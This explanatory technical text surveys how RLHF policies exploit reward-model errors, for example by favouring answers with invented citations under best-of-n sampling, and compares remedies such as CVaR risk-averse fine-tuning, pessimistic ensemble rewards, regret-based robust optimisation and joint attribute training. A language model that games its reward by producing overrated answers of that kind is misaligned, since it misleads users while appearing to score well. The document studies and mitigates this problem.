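Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an invented citation, and the reward model gives such answers its highest scores. Two answers drawn at random include an invented citation only 2 per cent of the time, so this flaw costs at most 2 points of accuracy. A system that samples many answers and returns the highest-scoring one runs into the flaw far more often:

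| Answers sampled | Chance of returning an invented citation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 405 | 98% |

Policy training can amplify a reward model's errors. Under the usual KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If 1 per cent of the original policy's answers contain invented citations, and each of these scores 5 points more than the rest, which all score the same, then with β equal to 1 their share rises to 60 per cent.

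A reward model that misranks 10 per cent of comparisons, all between answers of nearly equal quality, can train a better policy than a more accurate model that sometimes rates bad answers highly. Choosing the wrong one of two similar answers does little harm. Accuracy counts every error equally and depends on how often each kind occurs in the test set, but optimising a policy against the reward model makes overrated answers more common.

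A robust loss can correct this flaw only if the training comparisons already contain invented citations that annotators rejected.

### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with three different reward models. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Agreement is the share of 5,000 held-out pairs that the training and gold models ranked the same way.

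| Reward model used in training | Agreement with gold | Policy results |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 73.6% | Strongest overoptimisation |
| Small, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons with gold labels | 85.7% | Gold reward often peaks, then levels off or falls |
| Large | 95.2% | All training methods reach similar gold reward |

Higher agreement was associated with less overoptimisation, so accuracy carries some information about policy quality. But three reward models that differ in size and training can't show how precise the relationship is. The gold model also supplied the fine-tuning labels for one of the three models.

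Reward models with similar accuracy can still produce very different policies. Hong and colleagues' two 8-billion-parameter reward models were almost equally accurate on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with one gave much shorter answers than the policy trained with the other.

### CVaR of losses and CVaR of rewards

Robust reward-model training applies CVaR to the losses on training comparisons. Risk-averse policy training applies it to the scores of the policy's answers, where the tail consists of the lowest values instead of the highest. In the following example, a reward model has one training comparison for each of five prompts, and the policy has written one answer to each:

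| Prompt | Margin in training | Training loss | Score of the policy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.05 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0.13 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.31 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0.31 | 2 |
| E | −2 | 2.13 | 4 |

At α = 0.2, the tail is one item out of five. The CVaR of the losses is 2.13, so robust reward-model training concentrates on prompt E. The CVaR of the rewards is −1, so risk-averse policy training concentrates on prompt A. It ignores prompt E, where the policy's answer has the highest score, even though the reward model's error there suggests that the score may be too high. Risk-averse policy training therefore protects against answers that the reward model rates as bad, but not directly against answers that it overrates.

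CVaR can also apply to a distribution of possible rewards for a single answer. Suppose five reward models score the policy's answer to prompt E at 6, 5, 5, 5 and −1. Their mean is 4, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is −1. Using the CVaR as the reward would discourage this answer, so this version can catch an overrated answer as long as at least one of the models doesn't overrate it.

### Training on the lowest rewards

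*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward model fixed and changes which answers PPO learns from. At first, the policy learns from every answer in a batch. The algorithm then gradually drops the answers with the highest returns until only the lowest fraction α remains. The start is gradual because the policy also has to learn what a good answer looks like.

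The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue online text without toxicity. The table gives GPT-2's scores on the worst prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

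The gains on the two toxicity tasks are far larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on film reviews is only about two standard errors. "Worst" refers to the prompts that were most negative or toxic before the policy wrote anything, so the scores don't measure how bad the policy's rarest answers are.

The main drawback was lower fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. The average return during training, which includes the KL penalty, was also lower than with ordinary RLHF.

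Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse policy scored better across all prompts, so it did not simply trade average reward for tail reward. It may have scored better because it moved further from the starting policy. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the film-review score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, which fits this explanation. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence from the starting policy would test it.

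#### One policy for several risk levels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to each prompt's answers separately and then average over prompts, so the tail includes the worst answers to easy prompts as well as hard ones. Their policy takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution without retraining. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of extra parameters, and another predicts the threshold where the tail begins.

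They compared this policy with policies trained at a single α using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives mean scores over the worst 20 per cent and the worst 80 per cent of answers for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Answers averaged | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.9 | One policy for all α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
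| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Safe-RLHF | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

On film reviews, training the policy at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised its score by 0.37 in the tail and lowered it by 0.10 over the worst 80 per cent. The standard deviation over five runs was about 0.25, so the loss could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the policy trained at α = 0.1 did better on both measures. A fully trained policy at α = 0.9 should be close to the best possible over the worst 80 per cent, so its lower scores on those two tasks suggest that training had not finished.

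The single policy needed 1 per cent more parameters and 8 per cent more training time than a policy with a fixed α. On Safe-RLHF, with Gemma 4 as the judge, separately trained policies won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons with the single policy.

#### Rewards learned from few comparisons

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) applies CVaR to uncertain rewards. Its method, UA-PbRL, is designed for datasets where people have compared some trajectories (sequences of actions) much less often than others.

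The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit assigns an unlimited reward to a trajectory that won both of its comparisons. A prior prevents this by acting like a few extra comparisons. If it adds one win and one loss against an average trajectory, a trajectory that won two out of two gets a reward of log 3 (1.10), and one that won twenty out of twenty gets log 21 (3.04). UA-PbRL learns the prior from the data, trains a model that produces a distribution of rewards, and trains a policy on the CVaR of its returns.

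Xu and colleagues report that UA-PbRL outperformed other methods in maze and robot-control tasks, especially in the worst case, and that it also worked for language models. In their introductory example, the cautious policy takes a longer, more reliable path, even though its expected reward is lower, because the evidence for the shorter path is less certain.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward for an answer whose true reward r is uncertain:

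pessimistic reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the possible rewards. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can replace the distribution of rewards with a worse one but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β). This is the same exponential weighting as in a KL set over comparisons, except that it gives more weight to low rewards rather than to high losses.

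If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The table applies both versions to the five scores for prompt E, which have a mean of 4 and a sample variance of 8.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −4.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −36.00 |

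The exact formula approaches the mean of the five scores as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. The approximation works for large β but falls far below every model's score when β is small. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, where the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. They suggest CVaR for distributions in which extreme rewards are more common.

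The formula connects three existing ways to combine reward models: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. It also gives a default for that multiple, 1/(2β), if β is the same number that sets the KL penalty in policy training. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both for simplicity and acknowledge that the two can differ.

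The argument for the pessimistic formula depends on expecting policy training to exploit errors in the scores. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it, since the same paper derives an optimistic formula, β · log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument. At β = 1, the optimistic formula gives the answer to prompt E a reward of 5.13 instead of 0.60.

*A Unifying Lens* reports no experiments, but Wang and colleagues tested two of the rules it covers. Policies trained with the average of five reward models reached a peak gold reward of 0.94, and subtracting the variance raised this to 1.00. Ordinary PPO with one reward model reached 1.20. The comparison puts the ensembles at a disadvantage because their members used smaller networks than the single reward model. Subtracting the variance also relies on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. If all five overrate the same answer, its variance is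 low, so its score stays high.

### Minimising regret instead of maximising the worst-case reward

Standard DRO at the policy stage chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable plausible rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), minimises the largest regret across all plausible rewards. For any given plausible rewards, regret is the gap between what the best policy for those rewards would earn and what the chosen policy earns.

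For a single prompt, their ambiguity set allows the true rewards of all the answers to differ from the reward model's scores by at most δ in total. Suppose three answers score 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 2. An ordinary policy without a KL penalty always gives the first answer. Standard DRO gives the first two equal probability, while DRRO gives them 75 and 25 per cent. The table shows each policy's expected true reward, depending on whether the scores are right:

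| True rewards of the three answers | Ordinary | Standard DRO | DRRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (scores correct) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0, 1, 0 (first answer overrated) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4, 1, 0 (first answer underrated) | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

DRRO stays closer than standard DRO to the reward model's ranking, which helps when the top-ranked answer is the best one and hurts when it is overrated. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO does at least as well as standard DRO whenever the scores rank all the answers correctly. But the ordinary policy does at least as well as either in that case, and the theorem does not cover the overrated answers that cause overoptimisation.

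In practice, their algorithm samples 16 answers per prompt, adds a bonus to the scores, and then applies an ordinary update with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. The bonus favours high-scoring answers that the policy rarely writes, so it works against concentrating all the probability on one answer. A "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one answer, while a "soft" version spreads it over the group. δ can grow as the policy moves away from its starting point.

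#### Results

The main experiment used the reward model with 85.7 per cent agreement. The table gives each method's highest average gold reward during training, relative to the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| DRRO, soft, with growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |

Standard DRO did much worse than using no robust method, which supports the claim that it was too pessimistic in this setting. Switching to regret was not enough to beat GRPO, because the hard version also did worse. Regret beat GRPO only with the soft bonus and the growing δ.

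Tuning may explain part of the difference between DRRO and standard DRO. Wang and colleagues searched at least 35 combinations of settings for DRRO but describe no such search for standard DRO, which used a fixed δ. Reaching peak gold reward also requires knowing when to stop training, which developers without a gold model would have to guess. The policy was small, its answers were at most 128 tokens long, and the judge was itself a reward model.

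Standard DRO here guards against errors in a finished reward model and doesn't change how that model is trained, so these results don't show that a robust loss makes a reward model too pessimistic.

### Joint training on preferences and attributes

Another remedy gives the reward model more information about each answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two final layers. One layer produces the usual score and learns from comparisons, while the other predicts separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity:

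loss = Bradley–Terry loss + squared error of the attribute ratings

Both layers use the same hidden states, so learning to predict the ratings can also change the usual score. This is meant to make it harder for a policy to raise its score through one superficial feature.

Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on Skywork's comparisons and HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. They then used prompts from Unified-Feedback for policy training and best-of-n selection, with n up to 405, and judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on Unified-Feedback. The joint model beat every alternative they tested in both settings, even when they used only its ordinary score.

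The alternatives were less consistent. ODIN, which separates quality from length, slightly raised gold reward in best-of-n selection but lowered it in PPO. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, did the reverse. Averaging two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, beat both ODIN and GRM but did worse than the ordinary reward model in best-of-n selection. A reward model that works well for one use may therefore fail for the other.

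According to a theorem in the paper, the average attribute rating is at least c times the ordinary score minus a constant ε. This would explain why the ordinary score is enough only if ε is small, because such an inequality holds for any two linear scores computed from bounded features once ε is large enough. The version that Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026 also highlights a 7-billion-parameter model that outperforms a 70-billion-parameter one at scoring answers, but this result doesn't measure the quality of trained policies.

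None of the alternatives in these policy tests used a distributionally robust loss, and neither Mandal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested joint attribute training, so their results don't show which of the two methods is better. The joint model also learns from attribute ratings that a robust loss on comparisons wouldn't use, so a fair test would have to separate the benefit of those ratings from the benefit of the training method. It could train four reward models on the same comparisons, with and without a robust loss and with and without the attribute ratings, and then compare their policies at equal KL divergence. The two methods could also be combined by replacing the Bradley–Terry term in the joint objective with a robust loss.
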